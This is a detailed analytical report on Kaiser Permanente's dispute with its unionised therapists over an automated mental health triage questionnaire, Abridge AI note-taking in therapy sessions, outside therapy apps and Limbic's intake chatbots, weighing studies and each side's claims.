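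The tests leave most of the rule unknown. The depression and anxiety scores rose and fell together in all four, so they cannot show which one matters, or whether the tool adds them up. Fifteen questions with four possible answers allow more than a billion combinations, and the rule might give special weight to some answers. It could also depend on the patient's age or location, or on which company has openings. Kaiser may even have changed it between April and June. According to Kaiser Permanente Division of Research's *Simple online e-visits growing in use among Kaiser Permanente patients*, an article from December 2025, staff regularly update the "questionnaires and algorithms" of its e-visits. (So Kaiser itself uses the word "algorithms" for what is behind them.)

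The simplest explanation for all four results is a short list of cut-offs that a person could write by hand, but a model trained on past patients could have given the same results. Members could find the cut-offs by filling in the form a few dozen more times and changing one score at a time, but every attempt would go into somebody's medical record, and it would be easier for Kaiser to publish the rule.

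### Seconds or four hours

In the same December 2025 article, Kaiser wrote that a health care professional reviews the answers in an e-visit and that the member gets a secure message "within 4 hours, and usually sooner." Kaiser Permanente (2026) repeated this in January. But NUHW says that the recommendations in its test runs appeared within seconds, as timestamps on the screenshots show, and that no clinician could have reviewed the answers that fast.

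The union is almost certainly right about this. Bhargava, Gayre and colleagues (2021), in *Patient e-Visit Use and Outcomes for Common Symptoms*, studied 21,070 early e-visits at Kaiser in Northern California for complaints such as sore throats and urinary tract infections. Physicians spent two to three minutes on each. A clinician is unlikely to need less time to read 15 answers about depression and anxiety and choose a treatment.

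But the article reported on a study of four other kinds of e-visit, for urinary tract infections, seasonal allergies, acne and international travel, so it may not have been about this one. The responses it mentions, such as a prescription or a suggestion to call the travel clinic, have little to do with therapy. Bhargava and colleagues didn't study a mental health e-visit either. So Kaiser may have described its usual procedure, in which a professional reviews the e-visit, and overlooked an exception for depression.

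Alternatively, both timings may be correct for the same e-visit. On a web page from the COVID-19 pandemic, Kaiser Permanente told members that they would get self-care advice immediately and, if they needed a prescription, would usually hear from a clinician within two to four hours. Kaiser's *E-visits* page for members in Hawaii also separates appointment recommendations, available at any hour, from personal guidance within 24 hours. In the anxiety and depression e-visit, software might likewise show the links immediately and a clinician might read the answers later.

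A later review could help, because a clinician who noticed a score of 24 could phone the patient the same day. But by then the patient might have booked with an outside company or given up, and the review would be useful only if the clinician had the time and authority to change the recommendation.

The union has not ruled this out. In the complaint, NUHW objects to the lack of "contemporaneous review", and its members told CalMatters that they had seen no evidence of clinicians reviewing the answers in real time, or at all. One way to check would be to ask whether the members who did the test runs received a secure message in the next few hours, but the complaint doesn't mention one.

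Kaiser could clear this up by saying who reads the answers and when. Its descriptions so far suggest more clinician involvement than the test runs do, in which members got a page of links. Kaiser Permanente's *Delivering high-quality behavioral health care* (2024) lists an assessment such as the PHQ-9 or GAD-7 as one way into care, "supported by clinician-guided navigation."

### Kaiser's answer to the complaint

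Kaiser gave its fullest reply in a statement quoted in *Kaiser faces complaint over automated behavioral health triage system*, from Becker's Behavioral Health. Kaiser again denied that the tool relies on AI for diagnoses, clinical decisions or judgments of medical necessity, and said that licensed professionals still make the clinical decisions. It called the tool an additional path to care and said that every screen shows a phone number for reaching a live person. It also said that therapists and NUHW representatives had given input during the tool's development. Kaiser also told KQED that the e-visit connects members to care more quickly.

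Kaiser's denial about AI covers three uses. If Kaiser does not consider a recommendation for Meru Health a clinical decision, that denial would be true whatever kind of software made the recommendation. Kaiser also says the screenings are not AI at all, which does cover the recommendation, but nobody outside Kaiser can check this without technical details. NUHW president Sophia Mendoza told Becker's Behavioral Health that the union objects to the tool "whether or not it technically employs AI."

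The first page of Kaiser's e-visit refers to "treatment decisions" based on the answers, which makes it harder to argue that the e-visit involves no clinical decision. Kaiser has described similar forms elsewhere in much the same way. Its page *Access to mental health and wellness support*, which lists Colorado phone numbers, invites members to answer a few questions that will help in "getting you to the right Mental Health Services." In its Northwest region, Kaiser was offering an online survey by April 2023 to "assess for symptoms like stress, depression, and anxiety", according to an announcement published by the City of Portland. The forms in these regions may work differently, but triage clinicians also assessed symptoms in order to direct patients to the right service.

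Kaiser is right that the e-visit is not the only option. NUHW wrote in one part of the complaint that Kaiser "requires" members to complete the questionnaire, but elsewhere it wrote that Kaiser encourages them to, and it described the phone route at length. However, Kaiser promised only that members could reach a live person, and did not say that person would be a clinician. If it is a telephone service representative, a member who distrusts the online questionnaire may only get a shorter one, read aloud.

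If therapists and the union had a say in developing the tool, as claimed, then NUHW knew more about the e-visit than its complaint suggests. But they could have commented on the questions without seeing the rule that turns the scores into referrals. Becker's gives no details about who was consulted or what they advised.

Speed is Kaiser's best argument. A patient can fill in the form at midnight and book straight away, without waiting on hold or having to explain a private problem to a stranger. In a November 2025 update, Kaiser Permanente (2025) listed online booking among its improvements in access to care and said that it had made its mental health assessments easier to find. It told Becker's that members now get non-urgent appointments in an average of six days and urgent ones within 48 hours. (Ilana Marcucci-Morris, the Oakland therapist, told CalMatters that she typically sees patients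 about two weeks after the new system has triaged them, but an average can hide many longer waits.)

Even six days is a long time to wait for a first conversation with a clinician. In the old system, patients had that conversation before the referral. Patients who follow a link to an app or a class may never have it.

### How well questionnaires sort patients

Studies of the PHQ-9 and PHQ-8 usually compare the score with a diagnosis. *Excess Burden of Depression* cites a review in which the PHQ-9 identified 77% to 88% of people who had major depression and correctly cleared 88% to 94% of those who did not. *Digitally managing depression* gives the corresponding figures for the PHQ-8, with a cut-off of 10, as 100% and 95%. These are good results for a form that takes a few minutes.

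But the e-visit uses the scores to choose a treatment, which is harder than detecting depression. Two patients who score 14 may need different care if one has just lost a job and the other has bipolar disorder. NUHW points out that clinicians also consider how long symptoms have lasted, how much they interfere with daily life, the patient's psychiatric history and any medical conditions.

Harimandir Khalsa, the Walnut Creek triage clinician, gave Romeo the example of a patient who is not sleeping because of a manic episode. In the e-visit, the patient could score points for sleep, concentration and restlessness. The total might look like moderate depression or anxiety, and no question would reveal the mania. The warning about extreme changes in mood would help only if the patient recognized the description. A clinician on the phone might notice that the patient was talking very fast.

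Patients may also give misleading answers. Marcucci-Morris told CalMatters that people with depression commonly minimize their symptoms. They can do that with a clinician too, but a clinician can doubt an answer and ask again. But some people are more open on a form. Sattler and McGovern concluded that online questionnaires can lead patients to report more about themselves.

Kaiser's research on e-visits for other conditions has limited relevance to mental health. In the study of four conditions, between 0.1% and 6.5% of patients needed follow-up care within seven days, depending on the condition. Bhargava and colleagues likewise treated the absence of follow-up within a week as a rough sign of success. This is reasonable for a urinary tract infection, because a patient who is still in pain will probably come back. A patient with depression may not come back, since lack of motivation and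 follow-through are, as Marcucci-Morris told Romeo, among the most common symptoms of depression. If Kaiser judged the mental health e-visit this way, it could count patients who gave up as successes.

Clinicians make mistakes in triage as well. Rush (2026), in *Can Digital Tools Fix Bias in Mental Health Triage?*, describes a study of more than 74,000 visits to children's emergency departments, in which staff were more likely to underestimate how urgently Black and Hispanic children needed care. The study was not specifically about mental health, but a tired clinician on a 10-minute call could make similar errors. With a questionnaire, all patients answer the same questions, and an organization can check the results across thousands of them. Rush also reports that experts worry tools trained on past records will repeat past discrimination. This would apply to Kaiser's e-visit if it was trained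 on such records, but not if it only adds up points. Rush concludes that the best approach is for software to collect standard information and for clinicians to apply judgment to it. The clinics that Sattler and McGovern studied used the PHQ-9 in this way.

Online forms may also reach some patients less well. In Sattler and McGovern's study, Hispanic and Latino patients had 40% lower odds of completing the questionnaire online instead of in the clinic. Patients on Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for older people, had 36% lower odds than those with private insurance. Kaiser found strong use of its e-visits for the other four conditions across races, ethnicities and languages, so the gap may be avoidable.

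None of these studies compares patients sorted by a questionnaire alone with patients sorted by a clinician. The therapists' reports cannot provide this comparison, because they often do not separate the e-visit from other changes at Kaiser. Melissa Stevens, a psychologist in a chronic-pain program, told Romeo that what Romeo calls an "AI-powered triage system" had made it much harder to refer her patients to psychiatry. Some ended up in group classes when they needed more care. But these patients started with a referral from Stevens, so they may never have filled in the e-visit.

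Kaiser has faced accusations about questionnaires before. In 2024, NUHW complained that Rula, an outside therapy company, was using patients' answers about their symptoms to review whether they still needed therapy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kaiser accused of violations months after state fine on mental healthcare* (2024). In February 2026, the US Department of Labor announced a settlement with Kaiser over several allegations, including that it "used patient responses to questionnaires to improperly prevent patients from receiving care." The announcement does not identify the questionnaires. Kaiser spokesperson Kathleen Chambers told Romeo that the matter did not involve AI.

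## AI note-taking in therapy sessions

Kaiser describes its note-taking software as generative AI, though it is uncertain whether its phone screening or e-visit involves any AI. The software records a visit, transcribes it and drafts the clinician's notes. Without it, therapists write these notes themselves, mostly between or after sessions.

### Abridge at Kaiser

Abridge, a Silicon Valley startup, makes the product. Kaiser Permanente (2024) announced in a press release on 14 August that doctors and other clinicians could now use it at all 40 Kaiser hospitals and more than 600 medical offices. Kaiser said that the tool required the patient's consent and that clinicians would review the notes before adding them to the medical record. The press release did not mention therapy, but The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026) reports that therapists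 can use Abridge too, and that it then records the whole session.

Clinicians do not have to use the AI note-taking software. Greene wrote in *Quality assurance informs large-scale use of ambient AI clinical documentation*, an article for Kaiser's medical groups, that it "was — and remains — voluntary". Kaiser spokesperson Vincent Staupe said that providers and patients can decline it, according to Proof News' *Why AI Scribes, Widely Embraced By Doctors, Spook Therapists*. The therapists agree that it is optional for now but fear that Kaiser will make it compulsory.

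### From recording to signed note

*From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (Kuhn, 2026) describes how such software usually works. A phone or laptop microphone picks up the conversation, and the device digitizes the sound and sends some or all of the data elsewhere for processing. Speech recognition software then finds the most probable words and tries to identify who said them. A language model turns the transcript into a draft note by repeatedly predicting what text is likely to come next, following instructions about the format. The clinician corrects and signs the note, and is responsible for everything in it.

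Each stage uses only the output of the one before, so early mistakes carry through. If a therapist asks, "Have you been thinking about suicide?" and the patient shakes their head, the microphone records only the question. The draft may leave out the patient's denial, which is important in a risk assessment. If the software also attributes the therapist's words to the patient, the draft may report suicidal thoughts.

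Mistakes are common in AI-drafted notes. Kuhn cites one study in which 70% of draft notes contained at least one error. He also cites a test of five products on simulated visits, in which about three-quarters of the errors were omissions. An omission is harder to catch than a false statement because the draft still reads smoothly. Therapists may have more trouble with omissions than most doctors do, since much of what they notice is never spoken. *AI Scribe in Specialized Rehabilitation*, a study of physicians and psychologists, offers some support for this. Most participants thought the software reduced their paperwork, but they reported omissions and thin coverage of patients' psychological and social circumstances.

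Kaiser's therapists have said less about accuracy than about privacy. Lisa Whelan, a clinical social worker in a Kaiser pain clinic in San Jose, told Proof News that the drafts were "pretty darn good" and that the transcripts helped at the end of a busy day. Ilana Marcucci-Morris, the Oakland therapist, told San Francisco's supervisors in July that she had seen AI make errors in patient care at work, but KQED did not report which tool she meant. She does not use Abridge in her sessions.

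### Storage and sharing of recordings

Kaiser has given three descriptions of what happens to the recordings. Greene wrote that the audio "is not maintained." Kaiser told The Markup's reporter that it stores recordings for no longer than 14 days. Staupe told Proof News only that Kaiser keeps the documentation for "a limited period" and then deletes it permanently. These statements are compatible if Greene meant that Kaiser does not keep the audio indefinitely. A transcript of a therapy session reveals almost as much as a recording, but Kaiser stated the 14-day limit only for recordings.

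UC Davis Health, which also uses Abridge, is more open about this. Its *Clinical Note-Taking Technology* tells patients that all recordings are deleted after 30 days and that the clinician can pause the recording during sensitive parts of the conversation. Kaiser's limit is stricter, but its therapists say they could not explain it to patients because managers had not told them about it. Marcucci-Morris, who is on the union's bargaining committee, summed up management's answers for The Markup's reporter as "We are compliant. That's it."

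Abridge's privacy policy allows it to develop new products from patients' conversations after removing identifying details, according to Proof News. Staupe said that Abridge does not train its AI models on Kaiser's patient data. That assurance is presumably based on Kaiser's contract with the company. Marcucci-Morris says that managers declined the committee's request to see proof of the safeguards.

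Recording a session carries more risk in therapy than in most of medicine. Nicole Alvarez, a policy analyst at the Center for American Progress, told The Markup that others could use mental health records against patients in custody disputes, immigration cases and decisions about jobs. Therapists traditionally write only a few sentences about a session, so a full transcript is a much more detailed record. It may also include private information about relatives who never agreed to the recording. Kuhn notes that recordings, transcripts and drafts can become relevant in litigation if a company or health system keeps them.

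The therapists described these as risks and did not say that a leak had happened at Kaiser. Whelan wants Kaiser to destroy each recording as soon as she finishes the note, which would reduce the danger without giving up the software.

April Dembosky reported in KQED's *Is AI Coming for Your Therapist’s Job?* that therapists also worry patients will hold back if they know software is recording them. This is plausible, but there is little evidence either way. In a Kaiser survey of 118 patients after visits with an AI note-taker, 8% reported some discomfort. Kaiser did not say whether any of them were in therapy, and the survey did not include patients who had refused the software.

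### Consent in practice

Kaiser told The Markup that "no one is recorded without their knowledge and consent." But Ligia Pacheco, a psychiatric social worker for Kaiser in Southern California, said that when she was a patient, her doctor told her the software would be on and did not ask for her consent. She objected, and the doctor stopped the recording but seemed uncomfortable. She later changed doctors.

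That is only one visit, and the refusal worked. But even a polite request can pressure a patient. Marcucci-Morris said Kaiser trains clinicians to explain that the tool reduces burnout and gives them more time with their families, which can make patients feel guilty about saying no.

### How much time the software saves

Kaiser argues that the software cuts paperwork and lets clinicians focus on the patient. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told the US public radio network NPR that help with documentation was a "clear positive use case" for AI. Psychiatrists spend an average of three hours per workday on documentation, according to research cited in *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations*.

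Kaiser Permanente Division of Research's *AI-assisted notetaking gains steady support from Kaiser Permanente physicians* describes Kaiser's largest evaluation, which covered Northern California from October 2023 to December 2024. AI note-takers saved 7,260 physicians nearly 16,000 hours of documentation across 2,576,627 visits. This averages about 22 seconds per visit, or a little over two hours per physician for the whole period, though frequent users saved considerably more. The physicians switched to a new vendor's software in 2024. Mental health was among the specialties most likely to use the software, but the study counted only physicians, which in mental health means psychiatrists and not the therapists in this dispute.

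Kaiser also checked quality in a 10-week pilot in early 2024, with more than 1,000 physicians and 63,000 visits. Greene reports that physicians rated the draft after 14% of the visits and gave 78% of those drafts four or five stars out of five. A more detailed questionnaire drew 1,252 responses, with an average score of 4.35 out of 5 and the lowest marks for thoroughness. A minority of users said that the tool left things out, made wrong assumptions or had trouble when several people spoke. These results are encouraging, but the physicians were judging drafts of their own notes and may have missed omissions.

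The best recent study from outside Kaiser is *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, published in April 2026 by Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues. They followed 8,581 clinicians at five academic medical centers, 1,809 of whom got access to an AI note-taker (Abridge or one of two competitors). They measured how working time changed for clinicians who got the software, then subtracted the change over the same months among clinicians without it. This removes trends that affected everyone, but most users had chosen the software and may have differed in other ways.

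| Change with an AI note-taker | All who had access | Those who used it in at least half of visits |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation, per 8 hours of scheduled patient time | 16 minutes less | 27 minutes less |
| All work in the electronic record, per 8 hours of scheduled patient time | 13 minutes less | 21 minutes less |
| Visits per week | 0.5 more | 1.0 more |

The time clinicians spent working in the record outside scheduled hours did not change significantly. Time savings also vary by product. Rotenstein and colleagues cite a randomized trial of two note-takers in which one cut documentation time by 9.5% and the other did not reduce it.

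AI note-taking may reduce clinicians' burnout. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* reports that among 263 physicians and advanced practitioners in six health systems, the share with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days of using an AI scribe. A month is a short time, though, and the improvement may fade as the novelty wears off.

Rotenstein and colleagues studied only physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The rehabilitation study included psychologists but recorded their impressions, not their hours. Therapists could save less time than doctors, because they see fewer patients a day and often write short notes. They could also save more, because an hour of conversation is hard to reconstruct from memory.

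### Time reserved for work outside sessions

The therapists' contract reserves part of each week for work other than seeing patients, such as writing notes, answering messages, preparing for sessions, and talking to colleagues and social service agencies. Kaiser calls this work indirect patient care. The time reserved for it was a central issue in the ten-week strike of 2022.

Before that strike, therapists had 15% of their time for such work. In a 40-hour week, that meant 34 hours for patients and six for everything else, according to a Kaiser executive quoted on Portside. Just before the strike, Kaiser offered 18%, according to its *KP offers NUHW bargaining dates; extends last proposal*. The final contract gave therapists "nearly two additional hours per week", according to NUHW's *Northern California Kaiser therapists win major gains as strike concludes* (2022). That brought the total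 close to eight hours, or 20%.

Kaiser has wanted to change this in the current talks. In August 2025, it proposed an allocation closer to Southern California's, so that clinicians could "reserve more time for patient appointments" (Kaiser Permanente, 2025). The contract there guarantees five hours a week, according to NUHW's *Kaiser Mental Health Professionals Vote to Ratify Four-Year Contract*. By April 2026, Kaiser was offering to keep the 20% but redefine it. It argued in *Bargaining continues with key proposals on the table* (Kaiser Permanente, 2026) that hours in training or department meetings create no need for extra time away from patients, and called the present rule a "loophole." It conceded that most therapists would see "a small reduction."

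Kaiser seems to mean that it would calculate the 20% from fewer hours. Someone who works 40 hours, including 2.5 in meetings, would get 20% of 37.5 hours, or 7.5 hours instead of 8. Kaiser Permanente's *KP-NUHW Bargaining Update, Week of Oct. 10* describes an offer from the 2022 strike that used the same figures and paired them with a commitment to see 30 patients a week. On this reading, therapists would lose about a quarter of what they gained in 2022, and more in weeks with a lot of training.

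Kaiser also wants to drop a rule that therapists see one new patient for every five returning ones. It says the rule can delay appointments and that follow-up care now exceeds legal requirements. But a therapist who takes on new patients faster may end up with a larger caseload, and so more messages and notes.

Kaiser's stated reasons for these proposals do not involve AI. Therapists connect the proposals to AI note-taking because both could free time for appointments. Emma Olsen, a Kaiser psychologist in Vallejo, said in *Kaiser mental health therapists strike to uphold patient care* (People's World, 2026) that the proposals would make it much harder to return patients' calls, keep proper records and coordinate with other providers. An AI note-taker would help with the records but not with the calls.

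### More patients per therapist

Kaiser says Abridge helps clinicians "spend more time focused on patients." This could mean giving each patient more attention or seeing more patients. Dembosky described Kaiser as keen on the software because it would let clinicians see more patients in a day, and two therapists told Proof News they expected Kaiser to use the time saved as a reason to increase caseloads.

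A shorter allowance could also make the software less optional in practice. If therapists saved as much time as the clinicians in Rotenstein and colleagues' study, one with 30 hours of appointments would save about an hour of documentation a week. After losing half an hour of reserved time, that therapist would still gain about half an hour, while a colleague who refused to record sessions would have to do the same paperwork in less time. Marcucci-Morris, a union steward who represents colleagues under investigation for late notes, told The Markup that managers already often recommend Abridge to them as a way to avoid further discipline.

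The software cannot do a therapist's job, but it could reduce the number of therapists Kaiser needs. The extra visits in Rotenstein and colleagues' study were an increase of 1.7%. For a staff of 2,400, the same increase would provide as many appointments as about 40 more therapists. A contract clause requiring technology to assist therapists and not replace them might not prevent this, because a note-taker does assist them.

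Kaiser told its therapists in April that demand for mental health care had outgrown the supply of clinicians, so it might use the extra appointments to shorten waits. If it instead did not replace every therapist who retired or quit, the staff could shrink without layoffs.

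## Outside apps, online therapy companies and the Limbic chatbot

Kaiser also offers members free self-help apps and refers some patients to online therapy companies, which can ease the load on its own therapists. According to BenefitsPRO's *23k Kaiser nurses join therapists on strike over mental health AI concerns* (2026), Raul Figueroa, a Kaiser therapist in Sacramento, said during the March strike that Kaiser "increasingly wants its patients to rely on chatbots". In most of these services, however, patients get recorded exercises or talk to a human being. The table is based mainly on what the companies and Kaiser publish.

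| Service | What a patient gets | Known role of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | Guided meditations and help with sleep | None mentioned |
| Headspace | Recorded exercises and text chats with a human coach | The company has an AI companion, but it is unclear whether Kaiser members can use it |
| Meru Health | A 12-week program with a licensed therapist | None mentioned |
| Two Chairs | Therapy in person or by video | Optional note-taking |
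| Grow Therapy | Therapy by video | An AI coach for use between sessions, but it is unclear whether Kaiser patients can use it |
| Limbic | Chatbots for intake and for support | Central to the product, which Kaiser was evaluating but not using in April 2026 |

### Self-help apps

Calm is an app for mindfulness, meditation and better sleep. Kaiser Permanente said its clinicians reviewed many apps and chose Calm as one of the first two to offer members at no cost. Headspace has more than 3,000 exercises and lets members text with a coach. *Kaiser Permanente (Behavioral Health Programs)*, a CalPERS guide for California public employees, lists both among the free apps.

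Headspace's coaches are human, according to its *Frequently asked questions* for Kaiser members. They have a graduate degree in psychology or a related field, a coaching certification, or both. Members can text them for 90 days a year, but coaching is not therapy. If a coach thinks a member needs clinical care, the coach gives the member contact details for their regional Kaiser medical center, so the member may end up back with the phone operators. In Northern California, Headspace provides therapy to Kaiser members only if Kaiser refers them.

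Kaiser Permanente says in the small print of *The Headspace Care app* that the app is not a health plan benefit and that Kaiser may discontinue the service at any time. So a patient who follows the e-visit's advice to try a self-care app and picks this one has not yet received any mental health care under the plan.

A Los Angeles Times story from February 2026, republished by GovTech as *Unions Urge Guardrails as AI Expands in Mental Health and Medical Care*, reported that Kaiser offers apps "including at least one with an AI chatbot", but did not name the app. It could plausibly be Headspace, which has an AI companion called Ebb that helps people reflect on their feelings and recommends exercises. Headspace made Ebb available to organizations in May 2025 and says it is "not an AI therapist". But according to Headspace's *Who can use Ebb*, whether people who get the app through a health care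 provider have Ebb depends on the organization. Headspace's page for Kaiser members does not mention Ebb and advertises "human-to-human support".

If Kaiser members can use a chatbot in one of these apps, Figueroa's remark has some basis. The chatbot would still be an optional feature of a wellness app, which is very different from therapy.

### Online therapy companies

Kaiser's phone operators refer patients to outside companies including AbleTo, Grow Therapy, Two Chairs and, for children, Little Otter, according to NUHW (2025). The e-visit also sends some patients to Two Chairs and others to Meru Health.

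Two Chairs offers therapy with a human therapist, after an appointment to match the patient with one. Two Chairs' *What Kaiser plans do you accept* says Kaiser patients in Northern California need a referral to use their benefits with the company. A patient who misses three sessions in six months has to discuss whether to continue. Two Chairs' *Practice policies* for these patients let patients and therapists record sessions only with the company's own AI note-taker, and only if both agree. Patients who go to Two Chairs still see a human therapist, though not one at Kaiser, so the union's case against such referrals is about outsourcing.

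Meru Health is further from traditional therapy. Patients have an intake video call with a licensed therapist and then work through 12 weekly themes, such as worry, sleep and negative thinking. Meru Health says patients have about four lessons a week, which usually take 15 minutes or less. Patients can also message their therapist and get a free device that shows their heart rate while they practice slow breathing. The company does not mention AI in its description of the program.

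According to Romeo, the program includes up to four video sessions with the therapist, or about one every three weeks. Ilana Marcucci-Morris, the Oakland therapist, objected that this is "not weekly therapy". She said many of her patients had come back three or four weeks into the program in worse shape than when they started. She is most troubled by the patients who finish all 12 weeks and then turn up at a medical appointment with worse depression.

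Marcucci-Morris sees the patients who return to Kaiser, and presumably not those who recovered. Depression can also worsen during weekly therapy. But her account is a reason to check how patients do in the program, especially because the e-visit offered Meru to a member with moderate symptoms and gave no link to a Kaiser therapist. Meru advertises that it is "67% more effective than traditional therapy", but doesn't cite a study next to the claim. A better test would compare the program's Kaiser patients with similar patients who saw a Kaiser therapist, and would count those who dropped out. Some Kaiser therapists told Romeo that the apps and programs do give certain patients valuable information.

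At least one of the companies, Grow Therapy, has a chatbot. In April 2026, it announced an AI coach in its app that clients can chat with between therapy sessions (Grow Therapy, 2026). Licensed clinicians developed and monitor the coach's safety features, and Grow Therapy says the coach is meant to support care, not replace therapy. The company has not said publicly whether Kaiser's patients can use it.

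According to KQED, experts warned San Francisco's supervisors in July that Kaiser's contract proposals would let it freely outsource patients to companies that use chatbots, which Kaiser denies. Grow Therapy makes the concern plausible. Kaiser could keep AI out of its own therapy sessions and still refer patients to a company that uses it, and it has proposed sending more patients to outside providers. But Grow Therapy's clients also have a human therapist.

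### How Limbic's chatbots work

Limbic is the clearest example of AI in this part of the dispute. In April 2026, Kaiser told NPR that it was evaluating Limbic "to assist members in accessing care" and added, "Limbic is not in use at this time." Kaiser does not appear to have announced a decision since then. In August, Romeo wrote about both Kaiser and Limbic but described only another organization using Limbic.

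The company has two main products for patients. Kaiser's phrase about "accessing care" fits one of them, Limbic Access, an intake chatbot on mental health providers' websites. It asks new patients for their contact details, checks whether they are eligible, and then asks about their symptoms. Patients can type in their own words or use buttons and checkboxes. The questions include the PHQ-9, the GAD-7 and a scale that measures how much the person's problems interfere with work and social life, according to *Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments and Improve Clinical Efficiency*.

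Limbic Access uses machine learning to infer a patient's most likely diagnoses and uses them to guide the rest of the conversation. It then writes a report for the clinical team, including the patient's level of risk, and files it in the electronic health record. If a patient indicates an acute risk, such as an intention to die by suicide, the chatbot immediately directs them to emergency services and sends the provider a "crisis alert", according to *AI-driven mental health decision support linked to clinician resilience and preparedness*.

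In this respect, Limbic Access is safer by design than Kaiser's e-visit, which does not ask about self-harm. Unlike the e-visit, it also asks how patients are coping at work and socially. A simple form could do both, so neither is an argument for using AI. The machine learning could help by choosing better follow-up questions, but it could also get the diagnosis wrong and then ask unsuitable questions.

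Limbic Care, the other product, is a chatbot that patients talk to about their problems, which is closer to what therapists fear. Patients can open it from their portal at any hour and practice techniques from cognitive behavioral therapy, which teaches people to change unhelpful thoughts and habits. Limbic promotes conversational AI to health plans as support between sessions.

Limbic's marketing gives Kaiser's triage clinicians reason to worry. Limbic tells health plans that its AI agents "triage members to the right level of care" and enable treatment "for a fraction of the cost". It also promises to reduce the burden on intake and triage teams. On a page for health systems, Limbic claims 93% diagnostic accuracy but doesn't explain there how it measured this, and even a correct diagnosis would not determine the level of care a patient needs.

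Kaiser already uses a chatbot to question patients about other medical problems. Members can text it, and it asks follow-up questions "very similar to what would be asked in a physician visit", a Kaiser doctor in Washington State said in Becker's Hospital Review's *How Kaiser Permanente is using AI to meet patients’ needs faster*. Kaiser began piloting the chatbot in 2022 and later extended it to all members. An AI intake assistant for mental health would therefore be a bigger change for the triage clinicians than for Kaiser.

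### Studies in England

Limbic's founder and chief executive, Ross Harper, told NPR that its products are deployed across 63% of Britain's National Health Service (NHS) and serve patients in 13 US states. Much of the published research comes from NHS Talking Therapies, a program in England that people with anxiety or depression can join without a doctor's referral. Limbic's *The most proven AI in mental healthcare* says that Limbic Access is certified in the UK as a Class IIa medical device, which requires the company to follow set procedures for managing risk.

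The best-known study, *Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment* (Habicht, Viswanathan and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2024), compared 28 NHS services, 14 of which introduced the Limbic Access chatbot. Referrals rose by 15% in those 14 services and by 6% in the others, according to the researchers' own summary, *Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment with AI*. For every 1,000 earlier referrals, the services with the chatbot received about 90 more than the trend in the other services would predict.

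The increase in referrals was larger among some groups that often miss out on care: 40% among Black patients, 39% among Asian patients and 179% among nonbinary patients, though the last figure probably comes from a small number of people. Patients' comments suggested two main reasons: no human was involved, and the chatbot made people more aware that they needed treatment. The absence of a human, which therapists tend to treat as a defect, can make it possible for people who are ashamed or expect to be judged to ask for help.

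The services were not assigned at random, so those that chose the chatbot may also have been trying harder to attract patients. Harper and Max Rollwage are among the study's authors. In an earlier study of Limbic Access, Rollwage and colleagues (2023) concluded that such tools could make care more efficient and improve patients' outcomes. The company had first piloted the chatbot with 7,176 patients at one NHS provider, then sold it to others. The paper discloses that some of its authors developed and commercialized the product, and Rollwage's contact address is at Limbic. The findings may still be right, but these ties make independent studies more valuable.

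A difference between England and Kaiser also limits what the research can show. NHS services do not usually collect symptom questionnaires at referral, so Limbic Access gave their clinicians information they would otherwise have had to gather later. At Kaiser, a licensed clinician used to have the first conversation with a patient. If the chatbot replaced the clinician, patients would get less human assessment than before. If it replaced the e-visit and a clinician read every report before choosing the next step, they would get more.

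Kaiser might not entirely welcome the increase in referrals either. It says demand for mental health care already exceeds the supply of clinicians. If a chatbot brought in more patients and Kaiser did not hire more therapists, it would have to make people wait longer or send more of them to outside companies.

### Rogers Behavioral Health

Rogers Behavioral Health, a Wisconsin-based nonprofit with facilities in 10 states, is a closer comparison. In late 2024 it announced a partnership with Limbic. Fierce Healthcare's *Behavioral health provider Rogers to deploy AI chatbot from Limbic* described the intake chatbot as one option on Rogers' website, available at all hours, and said it would not replace clinicians or existing screening tools. By August 2025, Limbic was promoting its work with Rogers in a case study that also described an AI voice agent and "real-time routing and prioritization"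 of patients.

Staff told Romeo that patients had been placed in the wrong care since Limbic was introduced. Erin Quinlan, a behavioral specialist in Madison, said a recently admitted patient at severe risk of suicide needed inpatient care, but Rogers had placed the patient in intensive outpatient care, the lowest level available in her building. She estimated that her group classes, which usually have at least eight people, typically include at least one who should not be there. Kate Zolandz, a former therapist at Rogers' facility in West Allis, also saw more inappropriate placements and noticed that patients no longer seemed to be screened for past aggression.

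A Rogers spokesperson replied that "only licensed Rogers clinicians make admission, placement and treatment decisions" and that the tool only gathers information. Limbic did not respond to Romeo. On Limbic's website, Rogers vice president Signa Meyers calls the product "a game changer for access".

Both accounts could be true. A clinician who makes every placement still depends on what the intake assistant asked and how it summarized the answers. If it never asked about aggression, a busy clinician might not think to ask either. The problem would then be the choice of questions, as with the five-day window in Kaiser's phone script, and Rogers could fix it without giving up the chatbot.

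But the staff's reports do not show that Limbic caused the misplacements. Neither Quinlan nor Zolandz gave a count from before Rogers adopted the chatbot, and Quinlan did not say whether the suicidal patient had used it. Patients can end up at the wrong level of care for many reasons, including a shortage of beds or a clinician's mistake. NUHW also has an interest in the story. Rogers' mental health workers in West Allis voted 54 to 4 to join the union in April 2026, and NUHW helps fund Capital & Main, which published Romeo's article. Rogers could test the claim by checking whether patients had to change their level of care soon after admission more often once it adopted Limbic than they did before.

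### Therapy by chatbot

There is no public evidence that Kaiser provides the chat-based therapy its therapists fear. KQED reported in early 2026 that Kaiser had no therapist chatbot yet, and Kaiser's statement about Limbic three months later was about access to care.

Researchers who see promise in such chatbots are cautious about using them widely. Jodi Halpern, a bioethicist at the University of California, Berkeley, sees potential for them in cognitive behavioral therapy, which is relatively formulaic, but is much more guarded about therapies that depend on trust between two people. She told KQED that nobody should introduce chatbots on a large scale without first studying whether they are safe. John Torous, a psychiatrist at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, told NPR that current tools are "not well tested" and can be expensive to run. He expects a hybrid in which therapists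 provide the therapy and chatbots help patients practice skills and do homework.

Limbic Care and Grow Therapy's coach already fit that description. A hybrid could still reduce therapists' hours if an organization decided that patients with a chatbot needed to see a therapist only every few weeks. Meru Health's program already has that schedule, apparently without any AI. The patients who came back to Marcucci-Morris in worse shape had a licensed therapist throughout, but saw that therapist on video at most four times.

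## Therapists' jobs and the contract clause on AI

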